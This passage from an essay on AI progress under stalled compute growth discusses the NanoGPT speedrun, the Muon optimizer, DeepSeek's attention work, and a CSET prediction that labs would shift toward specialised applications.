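The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to showing what people achieve when compute can't grow. On the same eight chips, volunteers cut the training time roughly 5-fold a year, much faster than the small-scale pace of 1.5-fold a year. But they started from code that nobody had tuned for speed, aimed at a fixed and modest standard, and could borrow methods that richer laboratories had already developed. One of their inventions, the Muon optimizer, did spread to much larger models, so work under a tight compute limit can help at the frontier.

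DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention is another invention from a company short of chips. But DeepSeek's record is weaker evidence about a worldwide slowdown than it seems, because its own compute was growing and it could learn from American laboratories that had far more. If compute stopped growing everywhere, no laboratory would be ahead for others to copy.

Unlike the volunteers or DeepSeek, a frontier laboratory facing a slowdown in 2030 would still have a vast stock of chips. It would lose the growth in compute, and with it the gains from training larger models with existing methods. Its researchers could spend several years learning what those chips can do, but they would first have to give up habits and tools they built for scaling.

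An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted that better hardware and algorithms would only partly make up for slower growth in compute. It also predicted that researchers would turn from general models to specific applications, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which didn't need record amounts of compute. In that case, companies would keep discovering algorithms, but many of their products would serve smaller markets and bring in less money for further experiments.
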